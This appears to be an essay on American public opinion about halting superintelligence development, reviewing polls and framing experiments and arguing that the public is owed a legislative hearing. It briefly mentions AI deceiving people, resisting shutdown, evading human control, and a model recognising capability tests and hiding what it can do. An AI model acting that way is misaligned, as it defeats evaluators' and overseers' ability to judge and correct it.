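One explanation is that few people really want to stop building advanced AI. If so, people would choose a milder option over a ban when a poll offers one, their answers would change a lot with the wording of the question, and hardly any would act on what they say.

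Alternatively, many people may want to stop building advanced AI while no decision-making body considers their demand, which would fit the second face of power. If so, polls should find support even when their wording and sponsor change, and some supporters should be willing to act. We should also expect legislators to neglect this demand more than others that are at least as popular, because otherwise ordinary gridlock would explain the neglect.

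The third dimension of power may also have weakened the demand itself. If so, people who hear that nobody can stop superintelligence should object to it less than similar people who haven't heard this, and object more once they learn that a limit could work.

### A ban against milder options

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, is the most direct test of whether people want to stop building more powerful AI. The institute, which does research and polling on AI regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on 10 and 11 June 2026 and asked them to choose between pairs of policies. Respondents preferred mandatory safety and security standards to a ban on AI more powerful than today's by 66 percent to 21. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, and standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8.

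These results form a consistent ranking, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. As in Romer and Rosenthal's model, what voters get depends on who picks the options. If the only options were a ban and no regulation, most voters would choose the ban, although most would prefer standards to either. Congress has passed neither standards nor a ban, so the national default is close to no regulation, which ranked last.

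The institute concludes that voters want AI companies to deploy AI safely and do not want an outright ban. But 82 percent of its respondents also agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it. This conditional prohibition on superintelligence resembles the one in the 2025 statement but does not require public consent. A voter could agree with it and still reject the ban, which would have covered any system more powerful than today's, including many far short of superintelligence. Some voters may also have expected the standards to serve the same purpose, since they included guardrails to stop AI from evading human control. Choosing standards over the ban therefore does not show that voters support building superintelligence.

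The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults about superintelligence for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025 (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" that significantly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The description included both the enormous benefits that proponents expect and the extreme risks that critics fear. Thirty percent said that nobody should ever develop it, and about another 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people can control it and make it safe. Sixteen percent were content to leave it to normal business processes or to have it as quickly as possible.

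Other pollsters have offered slowing down as a middle option. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, gave Americans four options for US companies. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. Earlier that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

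Support for stopping is about twice as high when polls don't offer a middle option. Verasight surveyed 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 for *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*. It told them that some experts wanted a temporary halt to work on AI that "can outperform humans at most tasks", to last "until stronger regulations are in place". Sixty-seven percent supported the halt, 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were unsure. In September 2026 Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar proposal, and over two-thirds agreed with it, according to Common Dreams. That figure doesn't separate people who wanted the proposal's ban on superintelligence from people who wanted only its pause.

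| Poll | Form of stopping | Alternative | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Ban on AI more powerful than today's | Mandatory standards | 21% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until someone can evaluate safety | Three others, including slowing down | 30% |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Never develop superhuman AI | Several, including waiting for proof of safety | 30% |
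| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's | No regulation | 63% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Pause until stronger regulations | None (favour or oppose) | 67% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies show control | None (agree or disagree) | 82% |

Between a fifth and a third of Americans choose to stop even when offered a milder option, which contradicts the claim that nobody really wants to. But none of these polls shows a majority for a permanent ban on its own. The majority position is conditional and closer to the 2025 statement than to the Sanders–Casar bill.

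Shortly before the midterm elections, over half of US voters said they opposed companies building superintelligent AI (Mousicos, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, 2026). Some may have objected mainly to companies building it, and might have accepted a government laboratory building it instead.

### Who asks, and how

Advocacy groups have sponsored much of the polling on whether to build advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement, titled its survey *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The AI Policy Institute emphasised the preference for standards in its own survey. Each group could have reported the other's conclusion from its own data, since 73 percent in the Future of Life Institute's survey supported slow, heavily regulated development and 82 percent in the AI Policy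 Institute's survey endorsed a conditional prohibition.

Sponsorship seems to have affected the headlines more than the answers. Verasight paid for its own poll and found 67 percent in favour of a pause, close to the 64 percent who supported an immediate pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The share who would stop in Quinnipiac's poll and the share who answered "never" in Bryson Gillette's were both 30 percent, though the two answers mean different things.

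Pollsters without a position on AI have mostly asked about pace and regulation. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63 percent thought so in February 2026, while 2 percent thought it was advancing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) gives almost the same figure, 64 percent, from an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. People who want superintelligence never built and people who would like it five years later both have to answer "too quickly".

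*Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Both answers assume that development continues. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65 percent of the 1,330 adult citizens surveyed between 17 February and 20 March 2026 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, but it reports no question about stopping development. AP-NORC drew its respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling, whereas the AI Policy Institute used volunteers from online panels. Some of the best samples were therefore asked questions that reveal little about whether people want advanced AI to be built.

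Survey wording can lead people to express alarm. In September 2025, Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), published by the advocacy group Demand Progress, asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years, with examples including nuclear weapons and blackmail. Sixty-three percent said yes. Almost any technology could be used dangerously, and the examples made it harder to say no, so the result is weak evidence of what people would have worried about unprompted.

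People also agree with statements more readily than they choose between competing options, which probably inflates the 82 percent. A sign of this appears in Bryson Gillette's survey, where 52 percent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development. At least a few of them must have supported both.

Researchers can catch some of this by also asking the same thing in reverse. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) combined two statements in favour of slowing AI down with one against regulation that does so, and reversed the scores on the last. Its measure of support for a ban has no such check, and averages support for banning AI "smarter than humans", very large data centers and sentient robots. Someone who cares only about robots' feelings can therefore raise the score. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and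 Other Digital Minds* (2024), an earlier study from the same line of research, acknowledged that it had not systematically varied the framing of its questions, because doing so would have made the survey too long.

### A demand that can wait

A poll that asks only about AI also can't show how much people care about it compared with other issues. A voter may want superintelligence banned but still choose a candidate for his views on rent. The AI Policy Institute found that 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, which suggests that its influence on votes could grow.

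Voters who care about AI have had trouble telling the parties apart on it. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled eight policy areas better or worse than Donald Trump, respondents answered "about the same" more often for AI regulation than for any other area. Legislators may see these figures as a chance to win votes, or may conclude that waiting isn't losing anyone votes.

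Congress has enacted neither a ban nor mandatory standards, though standards beat a ban by three to one in polls. This complicates the charge that legislators are keeping a ban in particular off the agenda, because standards should have fared better if only a ban were being held back. They have done somewhat better, since milder bills have attracted sponsors from both parties. But neither policy has come to a vote, which suggests that whatever slows AI legislation in general explains much of the inaction on a ban. The polls support the weaker claim that Americans want more restraint than their government has imposed.

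### Wanting one thing and expecting another

In a Bryson Gillette survey, 64 percent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, but 67 percent expected somebody to develop it. These figures add up to 131 percent, so at least 31 percent of respondents both opposed its development and expected it. Only 23 percent thought that the government or the limits of the technology would prevent it.

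Not all of these people are resigned. Someone who would accept superhuman AI once it is safe, and expects developers to make it safe, expects to get what she wants. But a plurality expected companies to develop it with minimal safeguards, which means that many people foresaw an outcome they opposed. They may not be resigned either, because people can work against an outcome they expect. To identify who is resigned, a pollster would also have to ask whether people think they or anyone else could change the outcome.

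In the survey, 70 percent of people over 55 expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, compared with 64 percent of younger adults, yet older people were over-represented among those who opposed developing it under current conditions. If expecting superintelligence made people accept it, the older group should have been less opposed than the younger one.

The pattern for knowledge looks even stronger. Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 77 percent expected superhuman AI and 79 percent called possible extinction a good reason not to develop it, compared with 54 and 48 percent of low scorers. However, the test included questions on whether AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so people who had heard alarming news about AI scored higher, and the test itself produces part of the link between knowledge and worry.

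Americans have also become more negative about AI as it has spread. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*, 2026), and was 53 percent in September. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

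The public is getting angrier about AI, so people have not accepted it. Talk of inevitability could still have reduced the demand to stop, if bad news increased that demand by more. In that case, opposition would have grown even more without such talk. Only an experiment can separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the news.

### From an opinion to a signature

The largest relevant experiment was about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They wanted to know why parties said so little about AI and automation when so many voters were worried. In the control group, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene, and 66 percent of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

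The researchers gave everyone outside the control group one of three speeches by a fictional politician. The optimistic speech promised new jobs and support for AI, the pessimistic one warned of job losses and promised to protect workers, and the balanced one combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three matching petitions on Change.org. The table shows the change each speech caused, in percentage points, compared with no speech.

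| Speech | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses | Willing to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic speech persuaded people that politicians should act but didn't make them more willing to act themselves. The other two speeches made them less willing. The speeches also mostly moved people away from their earlier views, so the public became less polarised. None of the effects on policy views remained when 2,991 of the respondents answered a follow-up survey about two months later.

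Almost 43 percent of the whole sample said they intended to sign a petition, but only about 3 percent signed one. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, 36 percent the pessimistic one and 12 percent the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3 percent would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, but that assumes someone presents the petition to every adult.

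The drop from 43 to 3 percent is the best evidence that concern about AI is shallow, although it could have other causes. The polling company would not let the researchers offer the link when people chose a petition, so the link came at the end of the survey, when many probably wanted to leave. Others may have disliked signing in public, even though the researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition to reassure them. A petition on rents or hospitals might also have lost most of its supporters between promising to sign and clicking the link. Without such a petition for comparison, nobody can say that AI petitions lose more supporters than others do.

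Battiston and colleagues think their results explain why parties avoid the subject. Populist parties look for issues that divide people, but public opinion on AI moves towards the middle. Parties of the centre-left and centre-right can't easily use their traditional policies either. Each of the speeches, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, so a left-wing party would gain little by warning about AI. Parties also struggle to know which voters to appeal to, because it is uncertain who will gain and who will lose from AI.

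This explains silence by politicians' incentives and doesn't require a powerful group to block anything. The explanation may also apply to superintelligence, but fear of losing a job to a machine is different from fear of losing control of one. Fear of losing control might produce less drift towards the middle, because a compromise on extinction is hard to find.

### Changing the date

Claims that advanced AI is inevitable often come with a date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied that date. In March 2024, they randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in many professions, from nursing to software engineering, by either 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group was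 given no date.

The forecast dates had almost no effect on support for policies including retraining, a universal basic income and limits on automation. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about losing jobs, perhaps because people found it more credible than the earlier ones. Menon and Zhang concluded that beliefs about automation are "stubborn".

The result suggests that a forecast alone does not easily change what people want. But all three forecasts described AI as coming, and none mentioned that a government could prevent it. Someone who already assumed that nobody could stop automation would have learned only when to expect it. The experiment also ran before the models of 2026 made such forecasts much easier to believe.

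### Students in Germany

Interviews and group discussions can reveal reasoning that a poll misses. In *When the Future Feels Foreclosed* (2026), Siebold, Witschas and Mühlhoff draw on workshops they held with German high school students aged 15 to 18 in 2024 and 2025. The students repeatedly expressed hopelessness about the future and a sense that they could do little about it. The article calls this "AI resignation" and traces it both to daily dependence on digital services and to the story that AI is inevitable.

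The students' remarks were mostly about their own lives. Some tried to limit their phone use with app locks, then switched the locks off and blamed themselves. Others used ChatGPT for schoolwork and feared it was making everyone "dumber". One eleventh-grader had long hoped to be an architect but was no longer sure, because AI would probably soon be able to do the work.

Siebold and colleagues argue that this mood benefits technology companies. People who feel powerless keep using systems they distrust, which makes the claim of inevitability more believable and, over time, more accurate. This is a plausible account of how resignation could sustain itself, but it assumes that resignation is an effect of power, so it can't test whether power produced it.

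The workshops can't show how common the feeling is. The article reports neither the number of students nor a comparison group, and leaves most of the empirical detail to a companion paper. The workshops' material on AI stories and data ethics may have encouraged some of the remarks, as may the presence of classmates. German teenagers might also feel just as powerless about housing or the climate. The would-be architect may have been resigned or just planning a career sensibly. Asking whether the student would still want the job if AI could not do it would have helped show if they had lost interest in it or only stopped planning on it.

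### Getting used to what is coming

Psychologists have tested whether people come to like what they expect. Aaron Kay and colleagues (2002) surveyed 288 people before the 2000 American presidential election and varied how likely each candidate seemed to win. Democrats and Republicans both rated a candidate's presidency as more desirable the more likely it seemed, even when the candidate was not theirs, but people without a party did not. In a second study, 203 students rated changes in tuition fees as more desirable the more likely the changes seemed, provided they were large enough to matter to the students.

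If this applies to superintelligence, a confident forecast that it will be built could make people want it more, even if the forecast contains no information about its benefits. Likewise, enthusiasts who heard that a global ban was certain should start to see merits in the ban. Such an effect would therefore show how people cope with events, but it would not show that anybody had misled them. Kay's election study split 288 people across three political groups and several forecasts, which left few in each combination. A larger replication would be worth having before anyone relied on the result.

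Kristin Laurin (2018) found that expecting something may do less to make people accept it than living with it does. In one of her three field studies, people in San Francisco viewed a ban on selling plastic water bottles more favourably just after it took effect than just before, although they had known it was coming. Opinions of Donald Trump also became more favourable around his inauguration in 2017. On this evidence, most acceptance of superintelligence would come after somebody had built it. That fits the American polls better than Kay's results do, since most people expect superhuman AI and still object to it. However, the polls don't follow the same people over time.

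How certain a change seems may also affect whether people accept it. In 2012 Laurin, Kay and Gráinne Fitzsimons reported that people who read that lower speed limits were definitely coming tended to accept them, while people who read that the limits might still not take effect resisted them more. A campaigner who calls superintelligence likely but preventable might therefore provoke opposition to it, while an executive who calls it certain might reduce that opposition.

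### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have told a randomly chosen group of people that AI is inevitable and then measured their support for stopping it. The closest is by Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*. In June 2024 they gave 1,985 Americans one of three descriptions of how campaigns use AI, or no description. People who read about deception, such as faked recordings of candidates, became more supportive of strict regulation and even of an outright ban on AI development.

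The experiment by Jungherr and colleagues shows that a short text can change support for stopping AI, even if it does not mention superintelligence. This makes the support found in polls look a little less firm, since some respondents who endorse a ban may be reacting to the latest scandal. But the experiment did not vary whether AI was presented as stoppable, so it does not show how presenting AI as inevitable affects support.

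A suitable experiment would need at least four groups. One would read that superintelligence is certain, a second that it is likely but governments could prevent it, a third that governments will probably prevent it, and a fourth something unrelated. The texts about AI would have to describe the same benefits and dangers, because otherwise people might be responding to differences in those. The researchers would first check that the texts had changed what people expected.

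The researchers would then ask each person what she would choose if the decision were hers alone and, separately, whether she supported a binding limit, to tell resignation from a changed preference. Half of each group should answer anonymously and half expecting to give their names to other participants, so the researchers could see how many people hide a wish to stop.

Each person should also be able to take a real action, such as writing to a legislator, through a link on the same screen. Some participants should be offered the same action on another issue, to test whether people are unusually passive about AI. Effects on willingness to act may be small. The researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, roughly the size Battiston and colleagues found for petitions. They would also have to ask everyone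 again a few months later, because the effects of the politicians' speeches had disappeared by then.

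## Whether leaving the question undecided is a democratic wrong

Even if an experiment established what people want, it would not show that anyone owes them a decision. Legislatures never voted on whether engineers should develop the shipping container or the search engine, and hardly anyone feels wronged by that, though both changed millions of lives. Any political system has to leave most questions undecided, so leaving this one undecided is wrong only if it differs from the others in some way that matters.

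The best candidate for a democratic wrong is the risk imposed on people who never agreed to it. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who asks a family whether he should jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. The family would refuse, but at least the driver asked. Häggström points out that Sam Altman, who was then about to release GPT-5, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking.

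The argument behind the comparison has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are entitled to a say in whether others subject them to a grave risk.
2. Building superintelligence would subject everyone to such a risk.
3. When companies decide privately, the people at risk have no say.
4. So governments owe the public a decision on whether to build it.

### Permission to endanger other people

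In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father's wife complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that such a company wrongs people even if it never injures them, because it decides how much danger they live with and they can't check or contest its decision. They compare this with slavery under a kind master, who lets the slave do as he likes but could take that freedom away at any time. On this view, even a careful AI company wrongs people if only its goodwill restrains it.

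However, the entitlement to a say can't be a veto. Anyone who drives to work puts pedestrians at some risk, and nobody could drive if every pedestrian had to agree. Smith (2024) notes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to risk, but that attempts to define it run into "notorious puzzles". Häggström accepts that giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people. He concludes that AI companies instead need the population's collective consent, given through elections in which well-informed voters consider the risks of AI. A say in this sense is a share in a collective decision, and people are entitled to it only when the risk is grave.

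Robert Dahl, whose study of New Haven helped start the debate over nondecisions, held that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Fung and Gray (2024) recount in *The All-Affected Principle* that he thought this was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but that he also saw problems with it. For example, people who pay more tax are more affected by tax policy, so the rule might give them more influence. Some later theorists extend the rule to companies. Fung and Gray also describe forms of influence weaker than a vote, such as legally requiring decision-makers to review how their choices affect other people.

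Defenders of free enterprise will reply that people may do research and trade without asking permission, and that a society where they had to ask would have invented much less. Bogiatzis-Gibbons, in *Beyond Individual Accountability*, answers the libertarian version of this objection, associated with the philosopher Robert Nozick, by arguing that AI systems draw on open-source software, public subsidies and other people's data as well as their owners' labour. But the same is true of many ordinary products. A better answer is that property rights have never included a right to endanger others at will. Nozick himself thought that people could forbid a dangerous activity if they compensated those disadvantaged by the ban.

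Societies can usually let people take risks without asking permission because courts can make them pay for the damage afterwards, but no court could compensate anyone for human extinction. The case for freedom still holds for most AI products and research, so the entitlement should cover only the step that creates the grave risk.

### How grave the risk is

Some critics doubt that superintelligence poses a risk definite enough to discuss. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define something that nobody can yet conceive of. They reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. The analogy shows that a danger can be real before people understand it, but not that superintelligence is dangerous. Expert opinion is better evidence. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature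 Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent.

People who agree on the size of the risk can still disagree about whether to take it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept for the sake of AI. His own is 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström, who thinks the present risk is well above 10 percent, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2 percent risk, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be about 49 percent.

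Disagreement about the size of the risk is therefore a reason to discuss it publicly, since otherwise the people who expect to profit will decide for everyone. There has to be some threshold for which alleged risks warrant discussion, because anyone can claim that a new technology will end the world. In this case, the developers themselves have issued the warning. A company that warns investors of existential risks, as Anthropic did in its leaked prospectus, can hardly dismiss those risks as too speculative for public discussion.

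Holding back could also lead to deaths. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed ban would mean giving up beneficial AI capabilities. A patient might die of a disease that superintelligence would have cured, and nobody would have asked her either. Many philosophers think it is worse to impose a danger than to fail to remove one, but a legislature that prohibits superintelligence also stops other people from removing the danger. This is a serious objection to a prohibition but not to a public decision, because the patient also has a claim to be heard.

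Irreversible danger is a stronger reason for a public decision than profound social change. Some supporters of a public decision would rather argue for one without relying on the risk of extinction. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the social changes from advanced AI "may be so profound as to require democratic consent". But the internet also changed society profoundly, and few people think its inventors needed a vote.

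### Whether people already have a say

Elected legislators could regulate superintelligence at any time, and they are entitled to decide what to work on first. A senator who spends her term on rents and hospitals may be representing her voters well, especially if few of them would change their vote over AI.

That entitlement covers a legislature that considers superintelligence and decides to leave it for later, which is a decision under the 1963 definition. It is less of a defense for a legislature whose members never got the chance to consider the question. Legislators who set priorities also assume that a neglected question will still be open next year. They can return to rents after an election, but they can't vote to prevent superintelligence once somebody has built it. A full calendar is therefore a poor excuse for delay if superintelligence may be only a few years away, though it is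 a good one if superintelligence is decades away.

Companies have also tried to give people a say. In a 2016 interview quoted in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Altman said that OpenAI was planning to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. He explained that he would resent other people deciding what happened to him without his involvement. The political theorist Landemore recounts in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that in 2023 OpenAI funded ten teams to develop ways of gathering public input, and that Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest principles for its models. Anthropic trained a model on those principles and found it less biased in some areas than its standard model.

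Such exercises can improve a model, but the company still chooses the questions. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, warn that firms may leave contentious matters out of a consultation, intentionally or not. Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, make the same point: "Accepting inputs presupposes controlling the agenda". They want the public to decide whether to give AGI "a democratic greenlight", as well as to choose its guardrails. Publishing a company's principles doesn't give the public control of the agenda either. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) praises the thought that went into the document Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, but insists that transparency "is not the same as democratic authorization".

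The companies have not given people a say in whether to build superintelligence. Elections give people only a weak say, since no national election has yet been decided by the issue.

### What voters know, and whom they can bind

A public decision might still be a bad idea if the public can't judge the matter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that much of the public's lack of alarm comes from not understanding exponential growth. Supporters of rapid development could equally say that voters overrate the danger because they learned about AI from films.

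Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, sensibly proposes that specialists diagnose technical problems and citizens judge how much risk a society should bear. Aaronson may know much better than a nurse whether the chance of extinction is 2 percent or 20, but he has no special authority on whether a 2 percent chance is worth taking. This division is imperfect because citizens still have to decide whom to believe when specialists disagree, and the companies hold much of the evidence.

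Informed citizens don't necessarily turn against a technology. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a Deliberative Poll on governments' use of AI in resettling refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme and deciding on parole. The poll surveyed participants before and after they studied and discussed these uses, and they became more supportive overall as they learned more. But these were limited uses of existing systems, and people who studied superintelligence might become less supportive.

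Borders are a harder problem. If Americans decided to build superintelligence, they would expose people in Kenya and Peru to the risk without giving them a vote. A Latin American friend of Dahl's said, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because the results affected them so much. Fung and Gray take a similar case from a Neal Stephenson novel, in which a Texan billionaire fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get worse storms, and because they have no democratic way to influence him, they send spies and soldiers.

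Bogiatzis-Gibbons thinks states are very unlikely to give foreigners a vote, and this is surely right. A national decision can therefore meet only part of the claim. It would still involve far more of the people at risk than a decision by a company's board, and the legislature could be required to hear evidence from other countries.

An American prohibition would not bind China, either. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if the state believes that losing control of AI would be harmful enough. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) describe a race like that in the example of the ten states, where each country would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. They argue that countries need a credible way to monitor one another more than they need a world government. If Landemore and Tang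 are wrong, and China would build superintelligence whatever the United States did, American legislators would have a good reason to reject a prohibition. They would still need to hold a debate, where they could give that reason.

### A hearing and an answer

A right to have the question heard is different from a right to a particular answer, just as a defendant has a right to a trial but not to an acquittal. The question gets a hearing when a body with authority considers it on its merits, treats not building as an option, and gives reasons for its choice. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) proposes a similar duty for institutions that let the public help write rules for AI. They would have to consider what the public proposes, respond, and either adopt it or justify departing from it.

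The argument from imposed risk supports only a right to a hearing. Justifying a prohibition would require a further argument that the dangers outweigh the benefits. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) holds that being able to create AGI is not enough to justify creating it, but adds that this "does not entail that AGI development should be prohibited".

An engineer who wants to build superintelligence can therefore accept that the public is owed a hearing. If she thinks the case for building is strong, she should expect to persuade many people, and a legislature's approval would give her project an authority that no company board can. Lazar and Pascal consider the possibility that the public chooses AGI, and suggest that it should then fund its own developers alongside the private ones. The engineer would have to accept some delay and the chance of losing, and her opponent would have to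 accept that legislators who heard the objections and then voted to build had decided the question, not suppressed it.

Some opponents of superintelligence could not accept a majority decision to build it, because they think no majority may gamble with the lives of people who object. They are claiming a right to a particular answer, so they need an account of individual rights that forbids building superintelligence but permits driving, which also endangers people without their consent.

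A hearing is also worthless if it comes after the irreversible step. This sets a deadline, even if nobody knows the date, but it doesn't require every company to stop work while legislators deliberate. Congress has not had the Sanders–Casar bill long enough to have wronged anyone by not taking it up. The complaint will be much stronger if the new Congress also ignores the question while the companies get closer to superintelligence.

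### Four ways to put the question

A legislature could vote on whether advanced AI should be built, call a referendum or convene a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations. It could also require anyone who wants to build a system above a certain level of capability to get a public body's permission first.

| Procedure | Who writes the options | What happens without an answer |
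|---|---|---|
| Legislative vote | Sponsors, committee chairs and party leaders | Companies may continue |
| Referendum | The government, or citizens who collect enough signatures | Companies may continue |
| Citizens' assembly | The organisers, unless they let participants choose | Companies may continue |
| Approval rule | Legislators set the threshold and regulators design the tests | Nobody may build above the threshold |

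In February 2015 the British House of Commons voted by 382 to 128 to allow mitochondrial donation, a fertility treatment that creates embryos with DNA from three people. Members could not amend the regulations, which ministers had written, but they did decide whether the technology could be used. British law had prohibited the treatment until then, so the scientists and families who wanted it had to ask Parliament to allow it. AI companies don't need Parliament's permission to build advanced AI. The House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026, but a debate alone doesn't change what companies may do.

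Sweden's 1980 referendum on nuclear power left out an option and did not settle the question. All three choices involved phasing nuclear power out eventually, so voters who wanted to keep the reactors indefinitely could only leave the ballot blank or stay at home. Parliament then set 2010 as the end date, but Sweden still has nuclear power.

In Switzerland, citizens can force a national vote on their own proposal by collecting 100,000 signatures. Two-thirds of Swiss voters rejected broad limits on genetic engineering in 1998. In 2005 nearly 56 percent approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, and parliament has extended the moratorium repeatedly. These results suggest that voters can distinguish a broad limit from a narrow one. The United States has no national referendum, and even if it did, somebody would first have to define superintelligence in a sentence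 or two that voters could understand.

Organisers have run more than 1,000 citizens' assemblies and similar events worldwide, according to DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that their main weakness is that they depend on sponsors and tend to inherit questions framed by others. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 202 people from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado, as it reports in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. They discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI Act, so whether to build superintelligence was not on the agenda.

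An assembly in French-speaking Switzerland was freer because its members chose their own issues. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how 40 residents met for four days in November 2025 and settled on five issues: the role of the state, education, work, the labelling of human-made work, and responsible practices. They wanted to limit AI's power to make decisions by itself, but they did not choose whether anyone should build superintelligence as an issue. In a survey before the assembly, 63 percent of 734 respondents were very concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

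This is some evidence that people don't raise the question even when nobody stops them. The evidence is limited because only 40 people took part, an AI research centre organised the event, and Swiss residents may reasonably have concentrated on what their own government could do. If an assembly is meant to consider whether to build superintelligence, its organisers probably have to ask it to.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked its residents a question of this kind in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research. The city council halted the riskier experiments, and the city appointed a review board of residents who did not work in the field. After months of testimony, the board recommended letting the research go ahead with slightly stricter safeguards than the federal ones, and the council made those safeguards law in 1977. The residents were not chosen by lot, and they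 were judging a laboratory in their own city rather than a worldwide race. But they had a real chance to say no, and the riskier experiments were on hold until they decided.

An approval rule could use capability thresholds, as companies already do. The first version of OpenAI's framework, as Häggström describes it, rated each model from low to critical risk in cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and limited what the company could do at each level. He objects that no finite set of tests can cover every situation, and that a model able to recognise a test might hide what it can do. A public regulator would face the same problems. Computing power is easier to measure, and the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company that crosses this threshold takes on extra duties but doesn't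 need permission.

The standard for approval matters as much as the threshold. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide halt that could last for decades or centuries, until there is "justified confidence" that development will not cause catastrophe. Regulators who never felt confident enough could continue the halt forever without having to defend a permanent ban. A legislature could prevent this by requiring them to answer each application by a deadline and give reasons, and by voting on the rule again every few years.

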